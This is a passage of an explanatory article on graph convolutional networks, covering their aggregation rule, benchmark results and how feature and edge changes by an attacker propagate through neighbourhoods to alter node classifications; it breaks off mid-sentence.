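# How neighbourhood aggregation makes graph convolutional networks vulnerable

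## Node classification and what an attacker can change

A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network for data whose items are linked, such as papers that cite each other, accounts that befriend each other, or proteins that interact. It combines each item's data with its neighbours' data and uses the result to predict the item's category. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the design. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) showed that an attacker can make a GCN misclassify a chosen item with a few changes to the links or the data. Some of the paper's attacks change only other items. Combining neighbours' data helps a GCN classify well, but it also allows a change to one item to alter the prediction for another.

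### Graphs, features and labels

A graph consists of nodes and edges that connect pairs of nodes. In a citation network, each paper is a node, and an edge connects two papers when one cites the other. Kipf and Welling ignore which paper did the citing, so their edges have no direction. The degree of a node is the number of edges it has. The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per node, and an entry is 1 if an edge connects the row's node to the column's node and 0 otherwise.

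Each node also has features, the numbers that describe it before any processing. For a paper, these are usually a bag of words, with a 1 for each vocabulary word that occurs in the paper and a 0 for each that does not. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of features per node. A label is the category to predict, here the paper's topic.

Four papers are enough for a working example. Paper 1 has an edge to paper 2, paper 2 to paper 3, and paper 3 to paper 4. The vocabulary has two words, "neuron" and "theorem". Papers 1 and 2 contain only "neuron" and have the label *neural networks*; papers 3 and 4 contain only "theorem" and have the label *theory*. Then

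$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Papers 1 and 4 have degree 1, and papers 2 and 3 have degree 2. A hop is one step along an edge, so paper 3 is two hops from paper 1.

Node classification means predicting the missing labels in a graph where only a few nodes are labelled. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per topic. Cora, a network of 2,708 machine-learning papers in seven topics, therefore had 140 training labels, covering about 5% of its papers. Pubmed, with 19,717 papers in three topics, had 60, or 0.3%.

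The model still uses the unlabelled papers in training, because their words are in $X$ and their citations are in $A$. This setting is called transductive because the model trains on the whole graph, including the nodes whose labels it will later predict. In the inductive setting, the model must also handle nodes that were absent during training. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, argued that production systems need this ability because new Reddit posts and YouTube videos arrive constantly and retraining for each one is impractical.

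### Two ways to get a node embedding

A node embedding is a vector that a model computes to represent a node, and a classifier predicts the node's label from it. Some methods learn these vectors from random walks. *DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) starts several walks at every node, and each step moves to a randomly chosen neighbour. It then treats each walk as a sentence and each node as a word, and applies SkipGram, a language-modelling method that adjusts a word's vector to predict the words near it. Nodes that appear in similar stretches of walk end up with similar vectors. DeepWalk learns the vectors without labels or node features, and a separate classifier then learns to predict the labels.

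*node2vec* (Grover and Leskovec, 2016) biases the walk with two parameters, $p$ and $q$. Suppose the walk has just gone from node $t$ to node $v$. In an unweighted graph, the next node gets weight $1/p$ if it is $t$, weight 1 if it is a neighbour of $t$, and weight $1/q$ if it is two hops from $t$. In the four-paper graph, a walk that has just moved from paper 1 to paper 2 can go back to 1 or on to 3. With $p=4$ and $q=1$ the weights are 0.25 and 1, so it turns back one time in five. With $p=q=1$ both moves are equally likely, and the walk is the same as DeepWalk's. The gain over DeepWalk varied between networks. The F1 score averaged over labels rose from 0.211 to 0.258 on a network of bloggers, but only from 0.177 to 0.179 on a network of proteins.

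In both methods, a node's embedding is a row of free parameters set during training. A graph neural network instead learns a function that computes embeddings. Hamilton and colleagues describe a model that learns how to combine features from a node's surroundings and can compute embeddings for nodes that were absent from training. A GCN belongs to this family, although the original GCN experiments were transductive.

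An attacker who changes a word in a paper doesn't affect its DeepWalk vector, and changing a citation affects the vector only after retraining. A GCN, however, computes its embeddings from $A$ and $X$ whenever it predicts, so either change can alter its output immediately without changing the trained weights.

### Why use the neighbours at all

The main reason to use a node's neighbours when classifying it is homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to share a label. A paper on neural networks mostly cites other papers on neural networks, so its neighbours' words are evidence about its topic. In the four-paper graph, two of the three edges connect papers with the same label.

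Kipf and Welling caution that an edge need not encode similarity. Grover and Leskovec point to structural equivalence, where two nodes play the same role, such as hubs of separate communities, even though they are far apart. In the citation networks most common in this literature, though, a node's neighbours help a great deal in classifying it.

Li, Han and Wu (2018), in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured how much using the edges improves classification. They compared an ordinary fully connected network, which classifies each paper from its own words, with a GCN that differs only in multiplying by a matrix built from the edges. On Cora, with 20 labels per topic, the two-layer network without edges scored 0.559 and the two-layer GCN scored 0.798. With one layer, the scores were 0.531 and 0.708. The second layer therefore raised the score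 by about 0.03 without edges and 0.09 with them.

Li and colleagues do not state which papers they held out for this comparison, though their later experiments use random splits with 1,000 test papers. The result does not seem to depend on the split. Kipf and Welling ran a very similar test on a fixed split of Cora and, averaging over 100 random initialisations, got 55.1% without edges and 81.5% for the GCN. The gap was almost as large on Citeseer, another citation network (46.5% against 70.3%), and much smaller on Pubmed (71.4% against 79.0%).

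Label propagation spreads the known labels along the edges and ignores the words. In figures that Kipf and Welling take from earlier work, it reaches 68.0% accuracy on Cora, well above the network that uses only the words, but 63.0% on Pubmed, well below that network. How much a GCN's accuracy depends on neighbours therefore varies from graph to graph. On Cora, a defender who discarded the edges to prevent attacks through them would lose roughly 25 points of accuracy.

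### What an attacker can change

An image classifier with fixed weights processes each image separately, so an attacker who wants it to misclassify one test image has to alter that image, which leaves its other predictions unchanged. Zügner and colleagues observe that this follows from treating instances as independent, and that edges break the independence. They did not think the effect on robustness was obvious in advance. Using many nodes might make a prediction more robust, because the others outweigh one bad node, or it might let one manipulated node spoil the predictions for many others.

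Their paper separates feature attacks, which change $X$, from structure attacks, which change $A$ by adding or removing edges. Later work adds node injection, in which the attacker attaches new nodes to the graph without changing the existing nodes and edges. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) mainly divides attacks into those that modify the existing graph and those that inject nodes. According to *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026), injection is more practical because modification requires permission to alter what is already there, and extensive modification can set off alarms. That paper proposes an injection attack, so its comparison may be biased, but the point is fair for citations, since an author can choose a new paper's references but cannot rewrite an old paper's.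 The point is weaker for social networks, where a spammer can hijack existing accounts or add fake friendships between them.

Evasion and poisoning attacks differ in when the attacker alters the graph. In an evasion, or test-time, attack, the model trains on the clean graph, and the attacker then alters the graph on which it predicts. In a poisoning, or training-time, attack, the attacker alters the graph before the model trains on it. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) distinguishes the two by the attacker's capacity, noting that in evasion the model is fixed and the attacker cannot change its parameters or architecture.

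For images, evasion, which alters the inputs to a trained model, is clearly distinct from poisoning, which alters the training data. The distinction blurs in the transductive setting because the test nodes are already part of the training graph, so changing a test node before training also changes the training data. Zügner and colleagues conclude that evasion is unrealistic in this setting and that attacks should be tested by retraining the model on the altered graph. Evasion remains the natural threat to the inductive systems that Hamilton and colleagues had in mind, where a trained model keeps running while strangers add posts and accounts.

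Attacks also differ in where the change is made. Zügner and colleagues call the node whose prediction the attacker wants to change the target, and the nodes the attacker can alter the attacker nodes. An attack is direct if the target is the only attacker node, and indirect, or an "influencer attack" in their terms, if the target is not an attacker node. Their formal condition lets the attacker change any edge with at least one end at an attacker node, so taken literally it would allow an indirect attack to add an edge to the target. In the strict sense, an indirect attack leaves the target's features and all of its edges unchanged. If paper 1 is the target, rewriting paper 2 is an indirect attack in this sense, while adding an edge between papers 1 and 4 is a direct one.

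Without some limit the attacker could replace the whole graph, so every attack comes with a budget $\Delta$. Writing $X'$ and $A'$ for the altered matrices, Zügner and colleagues require

$$\sum_u\sum_i |X_{ui}-X'_{ui}|+\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}|\le\Delta .$$

The left side counts every flipped feature and every added or removed edge once. Changing paper 2 from "neuron" to "theorem" flips two entries of $X$ and adds 2 to the count, while adding the edge between papers 1 and 4 adds 1. Weighting a word and a citation equally is more a convention than a finding. A low count also does not make a change inconspicuous, so the same paper requires that the degree distribution stay close to the original and that any word added to a node fit with the words already there. Injection needs different limits, and *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) caps both the number of new nodes and the number of edges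 each may have.

A targeted attack tries to make the model misclassify one node or a chosen few, while a global attack tries to lower accuracy across the graph, as in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019). *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) focuses on targeted attacks because they are often harder to detect.

The attacker's knowledge also varies. A white-box attacker can compute the attack on the real model. The benchmark defines a grey-box attacker as one who has the training data and labels and uses them to train a surrogate, a stand-in for the real model used to work out the attack. Definitions of "black-box" differ. The benchmark uses the term for attackers who have neither the model's parameters nor any labels. *Navigating the Black Box* calls its setting strictly black-box but gives the attacker the true labels of a small set of test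 nodes, enough to train a surrogate.

### The datasets, and their several versions

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of small graphs. Cora, Cora-ML, Citeseer and Pubmed are citation networks, and Polblogs is a network of hyperlinks between American political blogs. A dataset's name doesn't always identify the exact graph used. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2017), in *Deep Gaussian Embedding of Graphs*, noted that most studies use a small subset of Cora, and extracted the entire network of 19,793 papers in 70 topics from the original data. They named a subset of 2,995 papers Cora-ML. Zügner and colleagues keep only the largest connected component of each graph, which is the largest part where every node can be reached from every other by following edges.

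| Network | Kipf and Welling | Bojchevski and Günnemann | Zügner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 nodes, 5,429 edges | 19,793 nodes, 65,311 edges | – |
| Cora-ML | – | 2,995 nodes, 8,416 edges | 2,810 nodes, 7,981 edges |
| Citeseer | 3,327 nodes, 4,732 edges | 4,230 nodes, 5,358 edges | 2,110 nodes, 3,757 edges |
| Pubmed | 19,717 nodes, 44,338 edges | 18,230 nodes, 79,612 edges | – |
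| Polblogs | – | – | 1,222 nodes, 16,714 edges |

The edge counts may differ partly because Bojchevski and Günnemann define their graphs as directed. The small Cora also has 1,433 word features while Cora-ML has 2,879, though both have seven topics.

These differences affect how far one can compare attack results. A budget of 5% of the edges allows about 237 changes on Kipf and Welling's Citeseer and about 188 on the version that Zügner and colleagues attack. Restricting the graph to its largest component also removes every isolated paper, which has no neighbours through which it could be attacked. The share of labelled nodes differs too. Kipf and Welling train on 20 nodes per topic, or 140 papers of Cora, while Zügner and colleagues train on 10% of the nodes, or 281 papers of Cora-ML.

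## How one layer combines a node with its neighbours

A changed word or citation reaches a GCN's prediction through its layers. Each layer takes one vector per node and returns a new one, built from the node's old vector and those of its neighbours. Kipf and Welling define the layer as

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\hat A\,H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

$H^{(l)}$ has one row per node, and $H^{(0)}$ is the feature matrix $X$. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each node's degree plus one. $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is an activation function, usually ReLU. For a single node $v$, writing $\tilde d_v$ for its degree plus one and $N(v)$ for its neighbours, the rule becomes

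$$h_v^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\sum_{u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\tilde d_v}}\,h_u^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right).$$

### The steps of the rule

Adding $I$ to $A$ gives every node an edge to itself. Without these self-connections, a node's new vector would contain only its neighbours' features.

The layer then weights each vector by $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u\tilde d_v}$. Without this weighting, a paper with 100 neighbours would get a vector about fifty times as large as that of a paper with one neighbour, because the layer would sum 101 terms instead of 2. Dividing by $\sqrt{\tilde d_v}$ compensates for the degree of the receiving node, and dividing by $\sqrt{\tilde d_u}$ reduces the weight of neighbours that have many edges. The result is close to an average, but not exactly an average. If a node has 100 neighbours and each of them has no other edge, the layer gives the node's own vector a weight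 of $1/101$, or 0.010, and each neighbour's vector a weight of $1/\sqrt{202}$, or 0.070, which is about seven times as much.

Next, the layer adds the weighted vectors. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, which suits a graph because a node's neighbours have no natural order.

Multiplying by $W^{(l)}$ turns the summed features into new ones that are more useful for the prediction. Every node shares the same matrix, so the number of weights does not grow with the graph. Kipf and Welling contrast this with an earlier design that learned a separate matrix for each node degree and did not scale to graphs with widely varying degrees. Because the matrix is shared, no trainable weight belongs to a particular edge. A GCN therefore cannot learn to rely on one neighbour less than another, since the node degrees alone determine how much each one counts.

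Finally, ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Without a nonlinear step, two layers would be equivalent to multiplying by $\hat A^2$ and a single weight matrix.

### The weights in a four-node graph

The chain of four papers from the previous section shows how the weights affect a prediction. Call paper 2 the target, $t$, and call papers 1, 3 and 4 $b$, $a$ and $m$. The edges are $t$–$b$, $t$–$a$ and $a$–$m$. To keep the arithmetic short, each node now has a single feature of +1, all trainable weights are 1, and the sign of the output is the predicted class. The example omits ReLU because it would set negative outputs to zero, so the negative class could never be predicted.

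With self-connections, $t$ and $a$ have degree 3, and $b$ and $m$ have degree 2. With the nodes in the order $t, a, b, m$,

$$\hat A=\begin{pmatrix}0.333&0.333&0.408&0\\0.333&0.333&0&0.408\\0.408&0&0.5&0\\0&0.408&0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row gives the weights for $t$: 0.333 for itself, 0.333 for $a$, 0.408 for $b$ and 0 for $m$. The output for $t$ is $0.333+0.333+0.408=1.075$ (summed before rounding), so the layer predicts the positive class. Node $b$ has a larger weight than $a$ or $t$ only because it has fewer edges.

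Changing the feature of $m$ has no effect on $t$ in one layer, although a second layer would carry the change to $t$ through $a$. Removing the edge between $a$ and $m$, however, does affect $t$ in one layer. It lowers the degree of $a$, which raises the weight of $a$ in the first row from 0.333 to 0.408 and moves the output for $t$ from 1.075 to 1.150. A change to the structure can therefore reach one hop further than a change to the features.

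Kipf and Welling list the equal treatment of self-connections and other edges as a limiting assumption. They suggest replacing $A+I$ with $A+\lambda I$ and learning $\lambda$ during training. With $\lambda=3$, the weights for node $t$ would be 0.6 on itself, 0.2 on $a$ and 0.224 on $b$. This would raise $t$'s own share of the total weight from 31% under $A+I$ to 59%.

### Where the rule comes from

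The word "convolutional" comes from signal processing, where a filter strengthens some frequencies of a signal and weakens others. On a graph, a signal $x$ is one number per node. The eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian, $L=I-D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, take the place of frequencies, where $D$ holds the original degrees. Writing $L=U\Lambda U^\top$, a spectral filter computes $U\,g(\Lambda)\,U^\top x$, which scales each frequency by a factor that the function $g$ sets. This is expensive on a large graph, since it needs every eigenvector. Kipf and Welling follow earlier work in approximating $g$ with a polynomial of order $K$, built from Chebyshev polynomials. Multiplying by $L$ moves values across one edge only, so a filter of order $K$ reaches exactly the nodes within $K$ hops, and nobody has to compute the eigenvectors. They then set $K=1$ and approximate the largest eigenvalue as 2, which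 leaves

$$\theta_0x-\theta_1D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}x.$$

This is the node's own value plus a weighted sum over adjacent nodes. Stacking layers restores the longer reach.

To reduce the number of parameters further, they set $\theta=\theta_0=-\theta_1$ and obtain $\theta(I+D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2})x$. The matrix in brackets has eigenvalues between 0 and 2. A component with eigenvalue 2 doubles at every layer and is 1,024 times larger after ten, while components with eigenvalues near 0 vanish. Their "renormalization trick" adds the self-connections before computing the degrees, which gives $\hat A$, whose largest eigenvalue is 1. In the four-node graph, the weights for $t$ before this change are 1 for itself, 0.5 for $a$ and 0.707 for $b$. The change reduces their total from 2.207 to 1.075. It also reduces $t$'s own share from 45% to 31%, so its neighbours have more influence, which matters when one of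 them may be hostile.

The derivation motivates the rule but does not show that it classifies well. To test how well it does, Kipf and Welling swapped other rules into the same two-layer network and compared mean accuracy (in percent) over 100 random initialisations.

| Rule in each layer | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev filter, $K=3$ | 69.8 | 79.5 | 74.4 |
| Chebyshev filter, $K=2$ | 69.6 | 81.2 | 73.8 |
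| First order, separate weights for node and neighbours | 68.3 | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| First order, one set of weights | 69.3 | 79.2 | 77.4 |
| Neighbours only | 68.7 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| Renormalised ($\hat A$) | 70.3 | 81.5 | 79.0 |

The renormalised rule was the most accurate on all three citation networks, though often by only about a point. Leaving the node out of its own sum lowered accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. A paper's own words may still matter in that case, because a two-layer model passes them to the paper's neighbours and back. Even so, the model was accurate without giving a node any direct weight on itself.

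### Message passing and other ways to aggregate

The GCN layer is one case of message passing. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) describes at least eight earlier models in one general form:

$$m_v^{(l+1)}=\sum_{w\in N(v)}M_l\left(h_v^{(l)},h_w^{(l)},e_{vw}\right),\qquad h_v^{(l+1)}=U_l\left(h_v^{(l)},m_v^{(l+1)}\right).$$

The message function $M_l$ computes what node $w$ contributes to node $v$, possibly using data $e_{vw}$ about the edge between them. The update function $U_l$ combines the summed messages with the node's old vector. In a GCN, the message is the neighbour's vector times $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_v\tilde d_w}$. The update adds the node's own weighted vector, multiplies by $W^{(l)}$ and applies ReLU. Later models keep this pattern but often replace the sum with another way of combining the messages. This choice determines what a neighbour can control in the node's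 new vector.

GraphSAGE, the inductive model of Hamilton and colleagues, can take the plain mean of the neighbours' vectors. It keeps the node's own vector separate:

$$h_v^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(h_v^{(l)}W_1^{(l)}+\operatorname{mean}_{u\in N(v)}\left(h_u^{(l)}\right)W_2^{(l)}\right).$$

Each neighbour of a node with $d$ neighbours has weight $1/d$ in the mean, whatever the neighbour's own degree, so having few edges no longer gives $b$ extra weight. Because $W_1$ and $W_2$ are separate, training can also make the model rely more on the node itself. Hamilton and colleagues report that keeping the node's vector separate improved performance significantly.

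GraphSAGE limits computation by drawing a fixed number of neighbours at random instead of using them all. If it draws 25 from a node with 100 neighbours, each neighbour has a one-in-four chance of being drawn, but one that is drawn contributes $1/25$ of the mean rather than $1/100$. A neighbour's average effect therefore stays the same, but its effect on any one prediction depends on whether it is drawn.

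Hamilton and colleagues also tried max-pooling, which passes each neighbour's vector through a small neural network and keeps the largest value in each position. One neighbour can then set any position by supplying the largest value, and the others cannot offset it, but that neighbour cannot pull a position below the largest value among the others. In their development tests, replacing the maximum with the mean made no significant difference to performance.

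Graph attention networks (GATs) learn how to weight the neighbours. Luo, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, write the weight that node $v$ gives to $u$ as

$$\alpha_{vu}=\frac{\exp(s_{vu})}{\sum_{r\in N(v)}\exp(s_{vr})},\qquad s_{vu}=\operatorname{LeakyReLU}\left(\mathbf a^\top[Wh_v\,\Vert\,Wh_u]\right).$$

Here $\Vert$ joins two vectors end to end, $\mathbf a$ is a trained vector, and LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. The formula turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. In the four-node graph, with $t$ counted among its own neighbours as is usual, equal scores give $t$, $a$ and $b$ a weight of 0.333 each. If a change to $b$ raises its score from 0 to 2 while the others stay at 0, $b$ gets 0.79 and the other two get 0.11 each. In a GAT, changing a neighbour can therefore change both its contribution and the weight of that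 contribution, and raising its weight lowers the weight of every other neighbour.

In principle, a GAT could use the same mechanism to ignore a misleading neighbour, but Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz (2026), in *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs*, doubt that it does so reliably. They cite earlier work in which trained GATs could not adjust their attention enough to ignore unhelpful neighbours.

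The graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds up the neighbours' vectors without dividing by anything. *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023) gives its rule as

$$h_v^{(l+1)}=\operatorname{MLP}^{(l)}\left((1+\epsilon^{(l)})h_v^{(l)}+\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u^{(l)}\right),$$

where MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, an ordinary fully connected network, and $\epsilon$ adjusts the weight of the node itself. The reason for the sum is that it preserves counts. Suppose one paper has a "neuron" neighbour and a "theorem" neighbour, and another paper has two of each. The mean is $(0.5,0.5)$ for both papers and the maximum is $(1,1)$ for both, but the sums are $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) puts the general point this way: a mean loses the size of the neighbourhood, and a maximum loses how often each value occurs.

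*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018), which introduced GIN, compares graph neural networks with the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, which can tell many graphs apart by repeatedly relabelling each node according to its own label and the collection of its neighbours' labels. The paper proves that networks that aggregate over neighbours can distinguish no more graphs than the test does, and that GIN matches it. The drawback is that GIN adds each neighbour's vector to the sum at full size. A fixed change to one neighbour therefore shifts the sum for $t$ by the same amount whether $t$ has two neighbours or two hundred, although the shift is smaller relative to the larger neighbourhood's total.

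For node $t$ in the example, with every trainable weight at 1 and $\epsilon=0$, the four designs compare as follows.

| Layer | Weight on $t$ | On $a$ | On $b$ | What the weight on $b$ depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.408 | Degrees of $t$ and $b$ |
| GraphSAGE (mean) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Number of neighbours of $t$ |
| GAT (equal scores) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | Features of $t$ and all its neighbours |
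| GIN | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |

None of these is robust in the way a median is, so a single neighbour can still shift the result.

### Training the classifier

Kipf and Welling's classifier stacks two layers:

$$Z=\operatorname{softmax}\left(\hat A\,\operatorname{ReLU}\left(\hat AXW^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right).$$

The softmax turns each row into probabilities over the classes, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the two weight matrices to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives a labelled node's true class a low probability. The loss includes only labelled nodes, so unlabelled nodes influence training only through aggregation.

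With 16 hidden units, the model's two matrices for Cora have only about 23,000 entries (1,433 × 16 and 16 × 7). Kipf and Welling trained it for at most 200 steps, processing the whole graph at each one, and stopped early when the loss on 500 separate validation nodes had not fallen for ten steps. To prevent overfitting, they also used dropout, setting a random half of the values to zero during training. They chose these settings on Cora and reused them for the other two citation networks.

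The GCN correctly classified 70.3% of test papers on Citeseer, 81.5% on Cora and 79.0% on Pubmed, with 1,000 test papers in each network. It beat every earlier method in the comparison. The best earlier method on Citeseer was iterative classification, which feeds predicted labels back in as evidence about neighbours, at 69.1%. On Cora and Pubmed it was Planetoid, which learns embeddings with the help of labels, at 75.7% and 77.2%. DeepWalk scored much lower, at 43.2% on Citeseer, 67.2% on Cora and 65.3% on Pubmed. All these figures come from one fixed split of each network. On ten random splits the GCN averaged 67.9%, 80.1% and 78.9%, so its small lead on Citeseer may be partly due to the split.

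### How tuned GCNs compare with newer architectures

These accuracies, published in 2017, are now mainly of historical interest, but the layer is still competitive. Luo and colleagues retuned GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT and compared them with graph transformers, which can let every node attend to every other node rather than only to its neighbours. For all the models, they searched over the learning rate, layer width, dropout and depth, and whether to add normalisation or residual connections. The best model was one of the three older ones on 17 of 18 datasets. The tuned GCN reached 73.14% on Citeseer, 85.10% on Cora and 81.12% on Pubmed, with the same number of training labels that Kipf and Welling used.

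On these three citation networks, the best GCN used neither normalisation nor residual connections, so the gain came from better settings alone. On other datasets, a "tuned GCN" can use a different layer. The residual connection that Luo and colleagues use adds the node's own vector, multiplied by its own weight matrix, much as GraphSAGE does. Removing this connection lowered accuracy from 91.27% to 74.84% on Roman-Empire, a graph of words from a Wikipedia article. A model that can weight a node separately from its neighbours may also respond differently to an attack, so findings about the plain layer may not apply to it.

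Some newer work reports beating even the tuned models. *GraphTARIF* (2025) presents a graph transformer and ranks it first on every dataset in its main comparison for which a result was available. *Can TabPFN Compete with GNNs for Node Classification via Graph Tabularization?* (2025) converts the graph into a table and applies a model pretrained on tabular data. On two networks of Wikipedia pages, Chameleon and Squirrel, that model scored 49.11% and 46.66%, against 46.29% and 45.01% for the tuned GCN. The Chameleon scores vary by three to four points between runs, so the lead there is weak evidence. Both papers also test their own methods, and rival methods tend to get less tuning in such comparisons.

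Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. He found that message-passing models held the best score on 52.8% of datasets for node-level tasks, compared with 30.0% for graph transformers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method's score was significantly worse than a score already published for the same method. Ritzert warns that the leaderboard may merge results from incompatible test procedures. The message-passing group also includes many models besides GCNs, so its lead shows that message passing remains competitive, but not that Kipf and Welling's layer outperforms the alternatives.

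Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz asked whether models need to learn the aggregation. They computed means, sums, maxima and minima over each neighbourhood in advance, repeated this for several hops, and trained an ordinary neural network on the resulting table. They count this method as competitive with tuned GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE on 12 of 14 datasets. The count is somewhat generous, as it includes Citeseer, where their method scored 70.48% and the GCN 72.72%. Often the mean alone was enough, while the same network without neighbour features did worse. On these datasets, the benefit of a graph neural network seems to come more from having the neighbours' features than from learning how to combine them.

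The strongest recent challenge comes from models pretrained on many datasets. Platonov, Bazhenov and colleagues (2026), in *A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction*, compared nine of them with graph neural networks, each tuned over 100 trials, on ten datasets from industrial applications. Six always did worse than the tuned networks. The other three typically did better but needed more compute per prediction. These three use prior-data fitted networks, which train on large numbers of synthetic datasets and then take in a new dataset, labels included, and predict in a single pass. The best of them, GraphPFN, came first on all ten datasets after further training on each one. Its margin over the better of two tuned GCNs ranged from about one point (79.00 against 78.02) to more than nine (81.06 against 71.68). GraphPFN's architecture includes message passing,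 so its predictions still depend on neighbours' features.

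## How features travel two or more hops

Kipf and Welling's classifier has two layers, so a change to the feature of $m$ reaches $t$ through $a$. An attacker who controls only $m$ can therefore shift the output for $t$ without altering $t$, its neighbours or any of its edges. Such a change can travel at most one hop per layer, and its effect on $t$ depends on the graph, the trained weights and the size of the change.

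### The receptive field

After one layer, a node's vector depends only on the node itself and its neighbours. Suppose that after $l$ layers every node's vector depends only on nodes within $l$ hops. Layer $l+1$ combines the vectors of a node and its neighbours, and anything within $l$ hops of a neighbour is within $l+1$ hops of the node. By induction, a $k$-layer GCN computes each node's output only from its $k$-hop neighbourhood. Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues call this neighbourhood the receptive field in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature* (2021). Wu, Long and colleagues prove in *LinkTeller* (2021) that nodes at least $k+1$ hops away have zero influence on a node's output in a $k$-layer GCN.

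The induction holds for any weights, any activation function and any size of change. It also holds for GraphSAGE, GAT and GIN, because they too aggregate only over neighbours. It does not hold for graph transformers. *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks* (Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues, 2023) describes these as the extreme case of adding edges, where every node is adjacent to every other.

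The limit applies only to features, and only while the edges and the trained weights stay fixed. As with a single layer, a changed edge can have an effect from one hop further away. If a new edge joined $m$ to a fifth node, three hops from $t$, the weight of $m$ in the two-layer output for $t$ would fall from 0.136 to 0.111, although the fifth node's features would never reach $t$. The limit does not apply to poisoning, because all nodes share the same weight matrices. A change made before training, within $k$ hops of a labelled node, can alter the weights and through them the prediction for any node in the graph.

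Receptive fields grow quickly with depth. In Kipf and Welling's version of Cora, each paper has four edges on average. If the network around a paper were a tree in which every paper had exactly four edges, its receptive field would contain 17 papers after two layers and 1,457 after six, more than half the network. In real citation networks, triangles slow this growth and hubs speed it up.

In practice, GCNs on these networks tend to be shallow. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) tried one to six layers on Citeseer and Cora in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, and the GCN did best with two on both. To change a two-layer GCN's prediction through features alone, an attacker has to work within two hops of the target.

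### Counting walks in the linear model

ReLU makes it hard to state how much one node contributes to another, because the answer changes with the features. Removing it gives a model in which the contribution is a fixed number. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) writes out the step for two layers:

$$\operatorname{softmax}\left(\hat A\,\hat A\,X\,W^{(0)}W^{(1)}\right)=\operatorname{softmax}\left(\hat A^2XW\right),\qquad W=W^{(0)}W^{(1)}.$$

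With $k$ layers the power becomes $\hat A^k$, as *Simple Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) shows. Wu, Zhang and colleagues introduced this linear model in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019). They wanted a faster classifier and found that removing the nonlinearities did not hurt accuracy in many applications. The linear model is therefore useful for classification as well as analysis, but it may respond differently to an attack than the nonlinear model does, even when the two are equally accurate.

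By the rule for multiplying matrices, the entry of $\hat A^2$ for nodes $t$ and $u$ is

$$(\hat A^2)_{tu}=\sum_w\hat A_{tw}\hat A_{wu}.$$

A term is nonzero only if $t$ connects to $w$ and $w$ connects to $u$, counting self-connections. Each nonzero term therefore corresponds to a two-step walk from $t$ to $u$, and its value is the product of the weights on the two steps. In the four-node graph, eight two-step walks start at $t$.

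| Node | Two-step walks from $t$ | Products | Weight in the output for $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | $t\to t\to t$, $t\to a\to t$, $t\to b\to t$ | 0.111 + 0.111 + 0.167 | 0.389 |
| $a$ | $t\to t\to a$, $t\to a\to a$ | 0.111 + 0.111 | 0.222 |
| $b$ | $t\to t\to b$, $t\to b\to b$ | 0.136 + 0.204 | 0.340 |
| $m$ | $t\to a\to m$ | 0.136 | 0.136 |

With every feature at +1 and every trained weight at 1, the output for $t$ is the sum of the last column, 1.087. Node $m$ contributes about an eighth of it, compared with a fifth for $a$, a direct neighbour. A third layer would raise the weight of $m$ to 0.159, because a walk could then stay at a node for one step. It would also connect $m$ to $b$ for the first time, with a weight of 0.056.

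The weight of a walk is the product of the entries of $\hat A$ along it, which equals $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_{\text{start}}\tilde d_{\text{end}}}$ times $1/\tilde d$ for every node in between. An intermediate node with many edges therefore reduces the weight of each walk through it. If $a$ had 100 edges instead of two, the weight of $m$ would drop from 0.136 to 0.004. When several walks connect the same two nodes, their weights add. An edge between $b$ and $m$ would open a second route to $t$ and raise the weight of $m$ to 0.222, even though $m$ would still be two hops away.

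### Influence scores and random walks

With ReLU back in place, the natural measure is a derivative. Xu and colleagues define the influence score of node $y$ on node $x$ as

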